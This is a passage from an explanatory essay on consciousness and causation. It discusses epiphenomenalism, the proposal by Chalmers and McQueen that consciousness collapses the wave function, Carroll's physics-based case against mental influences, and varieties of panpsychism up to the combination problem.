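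This answers the charge that epiphenomenalists refute themselves. Yudkowsky assumes that a belief is justified only if the process that produced it reliably leads to truth, and an epiphenomenalist can reject that assumption for beliefs about one's own present experience. But Chalmers also needs to account for memories and reports, which acquaintance does not cover. People are acquainted with the headache they have now, not with last week's. A memory of last week's headache is a trace in the brain, and if epiphenomenalism is true, that trace was caused by earlier brain activity and not by the pain. Reports are physical too. Yudkowsky points out that Chalmers's book is a physical object, so on this view Chalmers's acquaintance with anything is not among its causes.

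An epiphenomenalist can still give memories and reports some value as evidence. A falling barometer does not cause a storm, but it is a good sign of one because low pressure causes both. Likewise, one brain state might cause both a pain and the words "it hurts". A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who favours epiphenomenalism says that a law of nature guarantees this match, so it is no more of a miracle than the values of the physical constants. The commenter seems right that the match is no miracle. But we can check barometers against the weather, whereas people can compare reports with experiences only in their own case, and the same closed physical system produces any record they make of the comparison. The law also has to pair words with feelings that fit them, since a different law could have paired "it hurts" with a pleasant feeling. Some philosophers have built a separate argument on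 this fit.

The commenter adds that a zombie's sentences mean nothing, like the chirping of a bird, so a zombie doesn't draw false conclusions about consciousness. Another reader asks whether a zombie who says that the sun will rise tomorrow is also making meaningless noises. If so, the epiphenomenalist needs a further theory that nothing means anything without experience.

Epiphenomenalism is therefore consistent, but believing it means accepting that no pain has ever made anyone complain. Gertler thinks this damages common sense less than it seems to. Chalmers believes that zombies are possible but doesn't endorse epiphenomenalism. His zombie argument requires only that physical facts do not necessitate experience, which leaves open whether experience has any effects in our world. Yudkowsky, a materialist, asks why anyone who has added a non-physical property to the world would then insist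 that it does nothing. He thinks even Descartes's theory is simpler than epiphenomenalism.

### Consciousness and quantum collapse

Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, look for a place in physics where experience could act. In quantum mechanics, a wave function describes a system and can combine several possible states in a superposition. An electron, for example, can be in a superposition of two locations. Between measurements, its wave function changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation, but a measurement of its position always finds it in a single place. On the textbook account, the wave function has collapsed at random into one of the possible states. The wave function assigns each outcome a number called an amplitude, and the Born rule gives the outcome's probability as the squared magnitude of that number.

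In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner suggested that consciousness is what makes something a measurement, the word that Bell later wanted to keep out of basic laws. Chalmers and McQueen turn Wigner's suggestion into a model. They are exploring the idea, not endorsing it, and both have considerable sympathy with the many-worlds interpretation, which has no collapse. In their model, someone observes an electron as follows:

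1. The electron is in a superposition of places A and B.
2. A detector registers it. If the detector is not conscious, it joins the superposition, and is now in a combination of reading "A" and reading "B".
3. Someone looks at the detector, and the superposition spreads to the eye and then to the early visual areas of the brain.
4. It reaches the brain states that go with conscious experience. The person is about to be in a superposition of seeing "A" and seeing "B".
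5. Consciousness resists superposition, so the person ends up with one of the two experiences, with the probabilities that the Born rule gives. The brain, the detector and the electron settle into the matching states.

A dualist who adopts the model needs basic laws that lead from physical states to experiences, as in Chalmers's earlier theory, and others that lead from experiences back to physical states. A materialist can also adopt the model by saying that consciousness is a complex physical property that triggers collapse.

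Chalmers and McQueen think the objections to their proposal that consciousness collapses the wave function are circular. Philosophers reject interactionist dualism because it violates causal closure, which they take from physics. Many physicists reject the collapse proposal because it is dualist, which is a philosophical reason. If each group is relying on the other, neither has an independent objection to the two ideas taken together. This is a good reply to the objections, but it gives us no reason to think that consciousness causes collapse, when other physical interpretations explain the same experiments without it.

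The proposal has a poor reputation partly because popular authors such as Fritjof Capra have linked it to Eastern religion. Nothing in the model justifies the link. The model is a physical hypothesis in which consciousness acts through an equation with adjustable parameters, and experiments could show that the equation is wrong.

### Why nobody could wake from a nap

The simplest rule would be that consciousness can never be in a superposition. Chalmers and McQueen show that this cannot be true because of the quantum Zeno effect. The more often a quantum system is measured, the harder it is for the system to change.

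A quantum system that goes from state A to state B in one second when nobody measures it will be found in B if a physicist checks it once, at the end. If the physicist instead checks it ten times, at equal intervals, the chance of finding it in A every time is 78 per cent, and with a hundred checks it is about 98 per cent. This happens because the system passes through superpositions of A and B on its way. After a very short time the superposition is almost entirely A, so a measurement nearly always collapses it back to A. For *n* checks, the probability of finding it in A every time is [cos²(π/2*n*)]ⁿ, which approaches 1 as *n* grows.

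A complete ban on superpositions of consciousness would have the same effect as measuring consciousness continuously. A sleeping brain would have to pass through a superposition of unconscious and conscious states to wake up, and under the ban it would return to sleep every time. Consciousness also could not have begun in a universe that started without it.

Chalmers and McQueen therefore replace the ban on superpositions of consciousness with a tendency to collapse, so they can occur but are unstable. The mathematics comes from Philip Pearle's theory of continuous spontaneous localization, in which collapse is gradual and random. Pearle compares it to a game between two gamblers, one with $60 and the other with $40, who bet a dollar at a time on a coin until one of them has everything. The gambler who started with $60 wins 60 per cent of the time. In the model, each possible experience's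 share of the superposition rises and falls like a gambler's money, so the final probabilities agree with the Born rule. Collapse is faster when the experiences are very different, so small superpositions can last long enough for the brain to change, while large ones soon disappear.

The model needs a measure of how different two experiences are. Chalmers and McQueen take one from integrated information theory, without endorsing the theory. They cannot use Φ, the theory's measure of the amount of consciousness. Suppose a person in a dark room watches a screen in a superposition of green and blue. Seeing green and seeing blue may have the same Φ, so a tendency to settle on one value of Φ would not determine which colour the person sees. Chalmers and McQueen instead use the theory's geometrical shapes, which differ when the experiences differ. Okon and Sebastián, who developed the version with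 Φ in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* (2018), reply that interactions with the surroundings make a superposition of experiences with equal Φ extremely unlikely.

The repair implies that people must sometimes be in superpositions of experiences, which Wigner had thought absurd. A person in such a state would report only one of the experiences, unlike someone with double vision, who reports seeing two images. Chalmers and McQueen suggest that there may be something it is like to be in this state, though nobody could notice or describe it. They consider this a serious drawback. It seems especially awkward for a dualist, whose case rests on our knowing what experience is like.

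### Testing the proposal

Physicists can detect a superposition because its parts interfere, as light from two slits does. If a system shows interference between states that differ in some property, that property does not collapse quickly. By 2019 experimenters had found interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms. Chalmers and McQueen conclude that if simple particles are conscious in virtue of their position, mass or charge, consciousness cannot cause rapid collapse. A panpsychist could still propose that consciousness causes slow collapse.

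A quantum computer could provide a more specific test. According to integrated information theory, two units that keep swapping states have a little consciousness. An experimenter could put such a pair into a superposition of two states that the theory links to different experiences. If the pair then showed interference, the theory and rapid collapse by consciousness could not both be true. In 2016 researchers built a quantum device that was in a superposition of swapping two bits and leaving them alone, but it lacked the feedback that the theory generally requires for consciousness. Chalmers and McQueen say it would be foolhardy to bet against larger superpositions, so they expect the simplest version of their model to fail.

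Proponents could then say, for example, that a system is conscious only if its Φ is above some threshold. This makes the proposal hard to refute, since they could raise the threshold after each failed prediction. A test on a human being would prevent this. If an experimenter could isolate a person from their surroundings, prepare a superposition of two experiences and then find interference, that would be strong evidence against the idea that consciousness collapses the wave function. Finding no interference would support the idea but would not prove that consciousness was responsible. Nobody knows how to perform this experiment. Simulating a brain on a quantum computer might be easier, but the result would not show whether collapse depends on biology.

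Collapse also tends to produce a little heat, which limits how often it can happen. Physicists who work on collapse theories that don't involve consciousness have discussed looking for this heat in a large German cave that stays at 9°C all year. It would be much harder to find in a warm brain.

Even a complete success would not favour dualism over materialism, because no experiment could show whether the experiences or the brain states that always accompany them cause the collapse. Chalmers and McQueen prefer consciousness as the cause, partly because a basic law would then involve a basic property. But only someone who already thinks consciousness is basic can use this reason.

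Chalmers and McQueen also consider a world of "quantum zombies", in which brain states themselves resist superposition and nobody is conscious. Its inhabitants would behave as we do, with the same probabilities. Chalmers and McQueen accept that consciousness has only "a sort of dice-rolling role" in their model. Consciousness settles whether someone says "I see red" or "I see blue", but it doesn't make anyone more likely to say "I am conscious". The model therefore only partly solves the puzzle about our talk of experience. It makes experience one cause of what people say about it, which epiphenomenalists deny, but it doesn't explain why brains produce such talk at all. Consciousness would have a larger role if the experience of choosing made intelligent actions more probable than the Born rule allows. Chalmers and McQueen mention this option but do not find it attractive.

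### Carroll's case against new influences

Carroll argues that physicists already know the laws that govern the particles in a brain. These familiar particles interact through gravity, electromagnetism and the nuclear forces, and one quantum field theory, which Carroll calls the Core Theory, covers them all. It combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. It leaves out dark matter and the Big Bang, but physicists know that it works where gravity is weak and particles exchange energy below a certain limit. Experiments have confirmed the theory for exchanges of up to a hundred billion electron volts, while chemical reactions in living things involve less than a hundred. Physicists would have to be wrong about the theory's range by a factor of more than a billion for it to fail in a brain.

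An undiscovered field does not help the interactionist, because within quantum field theory, any field that pushed on the brain's particles strongly enough to affect behaviour would already have shown up in experiments. Nor does an extra mental property of electrons. If some electrons were "happy" and others "sad", as Carroll puts it, physicists would have to include more possible states when calculating how electrons scatter, and the calculated rates would contradict the measured ones.

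Carroll argues that the known laws don't fail just because a system is as complicated as a brain. In the Core Theory, a field at one point responds only to what is happening at that point, so an electron obeys the same equations in a rock and in a head. A brain also has a low density by the standards of particle physics, with about 10²⁷ particles in a volume of 1,260 cubic centimetres. Dividing that volume into cubes as wide as the electron's Compton wavelength, a standard length in particle physics, gives less than one particle for every 100,000 cubes.

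Carroll also describes what a new mental influence would have to look like. A particle's mass or charge might depend on the mental situation around it, or the probability of a quantum outcome might depend on something mental as well as on the Born rule. In the first case, energy and momentum would not be conserved unless some mental store made up the difference. Carroll says that neither pure thought nor existing data can rule out such changes, but insists that anyone who proposes one should give exact equations. The argument therefore shows that interactionism needs unusual new physics. It does not show that this physics would be supernatural, nor does Carroll claim so.

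A defender of interactionism can accept most of this and appeal to collapse. The Core Theory's main equation describes how a quantum state evolves when nobody measures it, and physicists disagree about what happens when someone does. Chalmers and McQueen propose that consciousness causes collapse. They give an explicit equation, as Carroll asks, but assume parts of the mathematics that nobody has yet worked out. Carroll mentions this idea without arguing against it in detail. He remarks that collapse would then be where the mind acts on the body, as Descartes thought the pineal gland was, and notes that many-worlds, pilot-wave and objective-collapse theories do not need minds. The proposal therefore works only if an interpretation that leaves room for consciousness to cause collapse is correct.

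In *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, Simpson (2024) gives a different reply to Carroll. Simpson proposes that the cosmos as a whole has mental properties, which explain why it is orderly. On this account, mind is the reason the laws of physics hold, so Simpson concludes that basic mentality need not change any known law or violate closure. This avoids the conflict with physics, but it does not give a person's pain any particular influence on that person's hand.

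Carroll has a general objection to replies that leave physics unchanged. If a physical state inevitably leads to an experience, which inevitably leads to some behaviour, we could leave out the experience and say that the physical state leads to the behaviour. Carroll concludes that, for all practical purposes, the experience has no effect. But this does not follow. If one domino knocks over a second, which knocks over a third, we can predict the third's fall from the first's without mentioning the second, even though the second knocks over the third. Carroll's argument does show that such an experience would make no difference to any prediction, so physics could never give us a reason to believe in it.

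### How good is the evidence for closure?

Nobody has tested causal closure by tracking every particle in a living brain. The case for it rests on extrapolation from experiments on simpler things and on the failure to find anything in the nervous system that known causes cannot explain. Carroll concedes that particle physicists usually study only a few particles at a time, so their data do not strictly exclude laws that apply only to complex systems. Physicists have also tested the Born rule, for example on a single spin in a solid, but that system is far simpler than a person making a choice.

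According to *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024), the belief that large things depend on small ones presumably began with everyday observations, such as that cloth consists of threads, and people then extended it to atoms and below, where everyday intuitions often fail. Several authors have used quantum mechanics to question reductionism, even in chemistry. These doubts make closure less obvious at the level of particles, but they do not support non-physical causes, because a physical whole that does not depend only on its parts is still physical.

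Extending the known physical laws to brains still seems reasonable. Physicists trust the same laws inside stars and in distant galaxies, and an interactionist has to explain why brains should be an exception. Arguments such as those about Mary and zombies do not provide that explanation, because they concern whether experience is physical, not whether it has physical effects.

Gertler thinks the exclusion argument needs more than this evidence could ever provide. She interprets closure as the claim that any effect we can fully describe in terms of structure and dynamics can, in principle, be explained in the same terms. She finds this plainly true, because an event described by its place in a network of causes and laws is already the kind of thing that such causes and laws explain. But the argument excludes other causes only if the description leaves out nothing about the event, and she regards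 this materialist assumption as untestable. If physical events also have an inner side that physics does not describe, experience might play a causal role there, which is how many panpsychists answer the exclusion argument.

Gertler may concede too much when she calls the claim plainly true. If a non-physical pain diverted a nerve signal, we could describe the diverted signal completely in terms of structure and dynamics, but its cause would include something non-structural. The claim is safe only if the pain's lawful effects may count as part of the dynamics. Chalmers and McQueen accept something like this when they allow that a mathematical account of our behaviour could leave out consciousness.

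But closure in this safe sense is not evidence against interactionism. If experimenters found that conscious brains collapse wave functions and unconscious ones do not, physicists would write down the law and measure its constants. Some philosophers would then say that closure had survived because the new law belonged to physics, and others would say that a non-physical cause had been found, though they would agree about every observation. If "physical" covers anything that has lawful effects, closure is true almost by definition, and a dualist can accept it. The exclusion argument needs the riskier claim that the causes physicists already recognise are enough to move the hand. That claim is probably true, but it could turn out false without anything supernatural having happened.

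## How does panpsychism place consciousness inside matter?

Panpsychists think experience belongs to the basic constituents of matter, so they don't need to find a place where it acts on matter from outside, as interactionists do. On the version Chalmers takes most seriously, the physical causes that move a person's hand to an aching tooth are fundamentally experiences.

Chalmers (2013), in *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, defines panpsychism as the thesis that some fundamental physical entities are conscious, so that there is something it is like to be a quark, for example. He suggests that this requires every member of some basic type, such as every photon, to have experiences, since one conscious photon would hardly be enough. Although "panpsychism" literally means that everything has a mind, he points out that panpsychists need not ascribe minds to the number two, the Eiffel Tower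 or the city of Canberra.

Panpsychism is a thesis about experience, not thought. Hardly any contemporary panpsychist ascribes thoughts to particles, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, though people often caricature panpsychists as believing that electrons have hopes and dreams. Chalmers expects a quark's experience to be much simpler than an experience of redness, which is itself much simpler than a stream of conscious thought. He says nobody can describe a quark's experience much further without a developed theory.

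Panpsychists also need not say that rocks think. Every person in a football crowd is conscious, yet few people believe that the crowd itself has a mind, and a panpsychist can say the same of a rock and its particles. Strawson (2006), in *Realistic Monism*, does not believe "for a moment" that stones and tables are subjects of experience. The conservationist John Muir wondered whether minerals might have some kind of sensation, but few thinkers have followed him, as Wishon notes in *Panpsychism, Panprotopsychism, and Neutral Monism*. Panpsychists still have to explain how a brain differs from a rock. The twentieth-century panpsychist Alfred North Whitehead thought that the basic events in lifeless matter thwart one another, so their mental sides average out to almost nothing, whereas a living body coordinates them.

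### The argument from intrinsic nature

The main idea behind today's panpsychism appears in two books of the late 1920s. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that physicists describe the world's structure but not the things that have it. The astronomer Arthur Eddington reached a similar view by considering measurement in *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928). Someone who weighs an object learns how a weighing machine responds to it, and Eddington thought that everything else physicists know about the object also consists of instrument readings. He added that their definitions are circular, since they define electric force as what makes a charge move and a charge as what exerts electric force.

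Wishon's comparison is with black holes. Astronomers work out a black hole's size and location from its effects on nearby matter, but no light escapes from it, so they cannot see what it is like inside. On Russell's view, physicists know all matter in roughly this way. The argument for panpsychism then runs:

1. Physicists describe basic things only by their structure, relations and effects.
2. Whatever has those relations and effects must also have an intrinsic nature, meaning what it is in itself.
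3. We know one intrinsic nature directly, that of our own experience, and it belongs to the matter of our brains.
4. The simplest assumption is that other matter has the same general kind of nature.
5. So the intrinsic nature of matter is experiential.

Shape looks like a counterexample to the claim about physics, because a ball's roundness does not seem to be just an effect or a relation. Alter and Nagasawa, in *What is Russellian Monism?*, reply that roundness consists in the arrangement of the ball's parts, and that physicists describe those parts by what they tend to do. They quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who says that "science finds only dispositions all the way down". A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, as flammability is a tendency to burn.

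Newman pointed out in 1928 that a purely structural description would have almost no content, because any collection with the right number of members would satisfy it. Alter and Nagasawa suggest avoiding this by letting words such as "cause" and "law" keep a meaning that does not come from structure. Physicists can then describe a causal structure while leaving open what has that structure.

Some philosophers reject the second step because they think there is nothing more to an electron than its dispositions. Critics of this view, including Russell, object that it leads to a regress. We understand flammability because we know what burning is. If burning were only a tendency to produce something else, and that were only a tendency to produce a further thing, and so on, we would never learn what any of them is.

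The regress argument is weaker than it looks. The rules of chess define each piece by how it moves and captures other pieces, yet anyone can understand the rules. Still, a game on a real board needs some object to serve as the bishop. Philosophers who believe only in dispositions have to say that nature, unlike chess, needs no such object. Chalmers allows that this is a respectable position, and adds that there is little clear evidence against intrinsic natures either.

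The third step assumes that dualism is false. For a property dualist, a toothache accompanies brain matter without revealing that matter's inner nature. Even if the ache is the inner nature of something, it belongs to a large part of a brain, and nobody has ever known the inner nature of a single electron by introspection.

The step from brains to other matter is the most doubtful. Eddington thought it "rather silly" to suppose that the unknown something behind instrument readings is inconsistent with thought, and then to wonder where thought comes from. Philip Goff, a contemporary panpsychist, argues that panpsychism is simpler because it needs only one sort of intrinsic nature. He compares this to physicists' preference for Einstein's special relativity over Lorentz's earlier theory, which made the same predictions but was less simple.

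But we know only one kind of matter from the inside, and we know it because it is conscious. Someone who had seen inside only one house, and found a piano there, would have little reason to expect a piano in every house. Panpsychists can answer that nobody has proposed a definite alternative to consciousness as the inner nature of matter. That is a reason to take panpsychism seriously, but it does not make panpsychism likely. Derk Pereboom has suggested that future thinkers may come up with an alternative.

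Eddington expected the rest of the background to be continuous with what he found in his own case, but did not suppose that it always has "the more specialised attributes of consciousness". Later in the book, according to the Gifford Archives, he argued that the basis of everything is mental and called it "mind-stuff". Russell, by contrast, called his position neutral monism, the view that the basic stuff of the world is neither mental nor physical.

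Contemporary philosophers group the theories that descend from these books under the name Russellian monism. Alter and Nagasawa define it by three claims:

- The basic properties that physicists describe are structural or relational.
- Other properties underlie them, and their natures are not wholly structural or relational.
- Some of these underlying properties are phenomenal, or are protophenomenal, meaning unfelt themselves but able to produce feeling in combination.

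A Russellian monist can therefore reject the conclusion that matter is experiential and hold only that its hidden nature accounts for experience.

### Nagel's four premises

In *Panpsychism*, Nagel (1979) gives an argument that does not depend on any claim about what physics leaves out. He thinks each of its four premises is more plausible than its denial, though perhaps not more plausible than the denial of panpsychism.

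- **Material composition.** A living organism is a complex arrangement of matter, with no other ingredient.
- **Nonreductionism.** Thoughts, feelings and sensations are not physical properties, and physical properties alone do not imply them.
- **Realism.** They are nevertheless properties of the organism, because there is no soul for them to belong to.
- **Nonemergence.** Apart from its relations to other things, all the properties of a complex system derive from the properties of its parts and the parts' effects on one another.

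These premises seem to entail that the parts of an organism have non-physical properties, which imply mental properties when the parts combine in the right way. Nagel extends this to all matter because any matter could end up in a brain. If someone brought matter from another galaxy to Earth and grew grass in it, a cow might eat the grass and a pregnant woman might drink the cow's milk, so that some of the matter became part of her child's brain.

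Property dualists such as Chalmers deny nonemergence, since they think contingent laws tie experiences to brain states. Nagel thinks such a regular connection is not enough, because real causes make their effects happen. He says that, given what heat and water are, water at normal pressure cannot get hotter than a certain point without boiling. A diamond's shape and weight likewise follow from its atoms. If only a contingent law connected brain states to mental states, mental states would in a sense have no causal explanation.

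This objection depends on Nagel's view of causation, on which an electron's charge and mass imply how it will interact with other things. Someone who thinks particles with the same charge could have obeyed different laws already accepts contingent connections throughout physics, so they have no special reason to object to one between brains and experience.

Nagel also explains why the hidden properties would not be physical. He counts a new property as physical if scientists infer it to explain physical phenomena, as they did with fields and antiparticles. Someone explaining only the motions of matter would have no reason to propose a property that implies feeling. A person who concludes from a drought that the rain god is angry, for example, has borrowed the idea of anger from human psychology. But Nagel allows that the mental and the physical may both derive from properties that are neither,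 a view he is still willing to call panpsychism.

He suspects that Realism may be the weakest premise. He finds it hard to believe that when a mouse is frightened, a small material object is frightened. But he sees nothing better to attribute the fear to, since it would be just as hard to understand how a soul could have a point of view. He ends by counting panpsychism among the rival answers to the mind-body problem, all of which he calls "hopelessly unacceptable".

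### Strawson on emergence

Strawson, who calls himself a physicalist, directs his argument at other physicalists. He uses "physical" for the general kind of thing that includes tables, chairs and experiences. He thinks it is absurd to deny that experience exists, so a realistic physicalist must accept that experience is physical. Most physicalists also believe that matter is in itself wholly non-experiential, and Strawson argues that they cannot hold both beliefs.

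A physicalist who holds that experience is real but that the basic constituents of matter lack it has to say that experience emerges from them. The usual comparison is with liquidity. A single water molecule is not liquid, but many together are, because they slide past one another instead of locking into a lattice. Another example is the pattern of hexagonal cells that forms in a thin layer of oil heated evenly from below. Strawson accepts both cases, and says they are easy to understand because a single family of concepts, such as shape, mass, charge and motion, describes both the parts and the result. He thinks getting experience from non-experience would be more like making things with size out of points that have none.

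The emergence of experience from matter would be brute if nothing about the matter explained it. Strawson thinks brute emergence would be a miracle every time it happened, and that if it were possible, nothing would be ruled out, including souls that emerge from bodies. Supposing that the first experiences were extremely faint would not help, because their emergence would still be unexplained. William James, whom Strawson quotes, made this point in 1890 by recalling a girl in a novel who excuses her illegitimate baby by saying that it was "a very small one".

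Physicalists might answer that matter is "proto-experiential", meaning not conscious but suited to producing consciousness. Strawson replies that something about matter must make it suitable, and asks how that could be wholly non-experiential. He admits that he is relying here on an intuition he has not argued for. Some unknown set of concepts might make the transition from non-experiential matter to experience as clear as the one from molecules to liquid. Goff objects that the step from tiny experiences to a human mind may be no more intelligible than the step Strawson rejects.

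Strictly, Strawson's argument would show only that some basic constituents of matter have experience. He extends the conclusion to all of them because he would "bet a lot" against such a deep division at the most basic level of nature. His argument also has limited force against property dualists, who agree that physical facts do not make experience intelligible and therefore appeal to laws of nature.

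### Chalmers's synthesis

In *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, Chalmers tries to accept both the best argument for dualism and the best argument against it. He calls this a Hegelian argument, in which materialism is the thesis, dualism the antithesis and panpsychism the synthesis.

He first distinguishes two senses of "physical". A property is narrowly physical if it is just a role that physicists describe. The role of mass, for example, is to resist acceleration and attract other masses. Broadly physical properties include these roles and whatever properties play them. If a certain simple experience played the charge role in every electron, it would be broadly but not narrowly physical.

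The zombie argument then loses its force against panpsychism. When people imagine a zombie, they imagine a being with the same physical structure as a conscious person, but they don't try to keep the intrinsic natures the same, since they don't know what those are. Chalmers calls such a being a structural zombie and accepts that it is conceivable. A categorical zombie would also share our intrinsic natures, and the ordinary intuition gives little reason to think one is conceivable. If the intrinsic nature of matter consists of experiences that together make up a human mind, copying everything about a person, including those natures, also copies the mind.

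Chalmers's panpsychism also preserves causal closure. When someone's hand goes to an aching tooth, physicists would trace the movement to charged particles in the nerves and muscles. The panpsychist agrees, and adds that the property that plays the charge role, and so does the pulling and pushing, is an experience. This breaks no law of physics, because the laws describe what such experiences do. The toothache consists of the particles' experiences and has its effects through them, just as a billiard ball moves another ball through the particles that make it up. The broadly physical world is therefore causally closed, though an explanation that mentions only the roles is incomplete.

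| Argument | If "physical" means only the roles | If it also includes what plays them |
|---|---|---|
| Zombies are conceivable, so the physical does not necessitate experience | The panpsychist accepts this | The panpsychist denies that such zombies are conceivable |
| Physical events have full physical causes, so experience must be physical | The panpsychist says that the causes are incomplete | The panpsychist accepts this |

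The synthesis needs experiences to play the physical roles and also to make up human experience. If particles had experiences that did not play these roles, those experiences would have no effects. If the experiences played the roles but did not make up a human experience such as a toothache, the exclusion argument would apply to the toothache just as it does in property dualism. Chalmers thinks the argument for the synthesis gives reason to take panpsychism seriously, but says he is "by no means confident" that panpsychism is true.

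### Does the feeling itself do anything?

Critics object that experience in this theory has effects only because it occupies a role, and that how it feels makes no difference. The possibility of structural zombies seems to support them. In a zombie's world, something unfelt plays the role of charge, but the particles move just as ours do and the hand still goes to the tooth, so the feel of the toothache looks irrelevant to the movement. Robert Howell developed an objection of this kind in 2015, using Kim's exclusion argument.

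Torin Alter and Sam Coleman replied in 2021 that experience can be a cause even if something else could have played its role. The general point is sound, since the steel in a bridge helps hold up traffic even if concrete could have done the same.

The comparison is incomplete, because an engineer can explain from the structure of steel why it bears a load, but no one can explain from the feel of an electron's experience why the electron repels other electrons. If the connection between an experience's feel and its role is contingent, the experiences that make up a pain and those that make up a pleasure might have swapped roles without changing behaviour.

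Mørch has proposed a stronger connection between feeling and effect, the phenomenal powers view, on which conscious states necessitate their effects because of how they feel. She argues that we experience a necessary connection between feeling pain and trying to avoid it, contrary to David Hume's claim that we never experience such a connection between a cause and its effect. If she is right, pleasure could not have had the effects of pain. Structural zombies could still be possible, because something unfelt might also produce avoidance. The proposal is plausible for pain, but extending it to electrons is speculative, since we don't know what an electron's experience would be like or why it would make the electron repel another.

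### Varieties of panpsychism

Chalmers's synthesis depends on constitutive panpsychism, the view that human experience consists, wholly or partly, of the simpler experiences of particles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a party, which consists of the guests' dancing and drinking and is not a further thing that those activities cause. On a constitutive view, someone's toothache likewise consists, wholly or partly, of the experiences of particles.

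Emergent panpsychists hold that the experiences of particles in the brain cause a new experience, such as a toothache. Gregg Rosenberg and Godehard Brüntrup think the particles go on having their own experiences alongside it. On the fusion view, which William Seager and Mørch developed independently, the particles' experiences merge into the toothache and no longer exist separately. Seager thinks the conscious brain then has no parts, whereas Mørch thinks it still has parts but they depend on the whole.

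Panprotopsychists deny that particles feel anything. Almost any materialist could agree, since materialists also think that feelings are made up of things that feel nothing, so Chalmers adds that the special properties of particles must not be merely structural, and that someone who knew all about them could in principle deduce what the toothache is like. Nobody can yet say what such properties are, and Colin McGinn has argued that humans may never be able to understand the properties behind consciousness.

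| View | Do the particles in the brain feel anything? | What is the toothache? |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive panpsychism | Yes, something very simple | Their experiences, suitably arranged |
| Emergent panpsychism, layered | Yes, and they continue to | A further experience that theirs produce |
| Emergent panpsychism, fusion | Yes, until they merge | A single experience that replaces theirs |
| Panprotopsychism | No | Unfelt properties that together amount to a feeling |

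Emergent panpsychists don't need to explain how tiny experiences add up to larger ones, which is the hardest problem for the constitutive view. But their view is hard to reconcile with the causal closure of the physical world. If a toothache is a new basic thing, we would expect it to have effects of its own. David Papineau argues that neuroscience and cell biology show no sign of such effects, and that this counts strongly against emergence of any kind.

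Chalmers and Strawson disagree about panprotopsychism. If experience cannot come from what is not experience, as Strawson holds, panprotopsychism fails for the same reason as materialism. Chalmers replies that the arguments against materialism show only a gap between structure and experience, and give no comparable reason to think that unfelt, non-structural properties could not make up experience. His reply shows that panprotopsychism is not already refuted, but without an example of such a property it is hard to judge whether the view could be true.

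Sam Coleman and others suggest that the protophenomenal properties are the very qualities we meet in experience, such as the achiness of a toothache, which exist unfelt in matter. On one version, a person feels the achiness when it plays the right part in their thinking and behaviour. This version treats the quality as basic and explains the feeling of it by function. A critic can ask why playing that part should make a quality felt, which is very close to the question Chalmers asked about global workspace theory.

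### How their defenders call these views naturalistic

Chalmers, Nagel and Strawson all regard their views as naturalistic, but for different reasons. Chalmers relies on laws and agreement with science. The synthesis fits these reasons better than his earlier dualism, because the world would consist of basic experiences connected by laws of the same form as those of physics. This view would need no separate laws to give particles their experiences, though it might need laws to produce human experiences if the particles' experiences do not combine into human ones by themselves.

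Strawson identifies the natural with the physical. According to Buckareff, Strawson denies that anything supernatural exists and thinks inquiry should follow the methods of the natural sciences as far as possible. But he rejects the claim that physics could in principle describe the whole nature of concrete reality. He calls that claim "physicSalism" to distinguish it from physicalism.

Nagel argues against "materialist naturalism", the view that physical science can fully explain everything. He thinks we should accept hidden properties of matter, like any other theoretical entities, if they best explain the evidence. He also thinks that appealing to God would not explain how beings like us fit into the natural order, because the explanation has to come from within that order. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), he calls mind "a basic aspect of nature" and also attributes purposes to nature.

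These reasons would not satisfy Carrier, because basic experience fails his test however lawful it is. Panprotopsychism could pass, and so could the view Nagel sometimes prefers, on which the basic properties are neither mental nor physical. In 2002 Nagel contrasted that view with panpsychism, which he described as "dualism all the way down".

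## Can tiny experiences add up to a human mind?

Constitutive panpsychists say that a toothache consists of the experiences of particles. William James gave the best-known reason for doubting this in 1890, in a passage that Chalmers quotes at length in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism* (2016). If twelve men are each given one word of a twelve-word sentence, and each thinks of his word as hard as he can, nobody is thinking the whole sentence, however closely the men stand together. James thought the same was true of feelings. If you packed a hundred of them together, each would remain the feeling it was. If a feeling of the whole group then appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, and nobody could have deduced it from the others.

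William Seager named this the combination problem in 1995. James's reason was broader, since he thought that nothing combines. He wrote that water is just the old atoms in a new position, and that its new properties are only the atoms' joint effects on our senses and on other things. Few philosophers now accept this, but many share his doubt that minds combine. It is easy to see how bricks form a house, but much harder to see how several minds could form another mind. James didn't think this refuted every kind of panpsychism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Panpsychism*, he wrote in a 1909 notebook that the reality he was arguing for was "of the psychic type".

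### Subjects, qualities and structure

Chalmers divides the problem into three parts. One concerns subjects, meaning things that have experiences. If every particle in a brain is a subject, we need to know how the particles together make up another subject, the person. James's twelve men illustrate this part.

Another part of the problem is the variety of human experience. Physicists recognise only a few basic properties, such as mass, charge and spin. If each of these is a kind of experience, there are only a few basic kinds, yet people experience a wide range of colours, sounds, smells, tastes and pains. Chalmers calls this the palette problem, because it is like asking how so few paints could produce so rich a picture.

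The remaining part concerns structure. Particles' experiences should be arranged much as the particles are, so a larger experience made from them should be arranged like a brain. But a person's visual field is not. Someone looking at a red wall sees a smooth expanse, not a huge jagged array of separate specks.

Panpsychists have several answers to the palette problem. Luke Roelofs suggests that we cannot recognise the basic ingredients of our experience because we only meet them in extremely complex mixtures. If so, our failure to imagine how a few ingredients could yield both redness and the smell of smoke is weak evidence that they couldn't. Sam Coleman, following Charles Hartshorne, speculates that colours and sounds lie on one continuous spectrum, with qualities between them that no human being has felt. That would answer Robert Adams's puzzle about where the taste of anise lies in relation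 to blue, but so far it is only a possibility. Patrick Lewtas proposes that each basic quality in human experience has its own counterpart among the fundamental ingredients, so no mixing is needed. But physics has too few causal roles for all these qualities, so most of them would seem to have no effects.

Chalmers thinks the best reply to the problem about structure is that a brain has more than one kind of structure. The layout of the visual field matches the pattern of visual information in the brain. But that pattern is somewhat arbitrary from the point of view of basic physics, and a panpsychist has to explain why experiences combine according to it. Chalmers says one could write down a law saying that they do, but he finds it much harder to see why the combination would be necessary.

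He also insists that a solution must deal with all three parts, whereas most proposals deal only with subjects. An answer to one part may conflict with the best answer to another.

### Zombies with feeling particles

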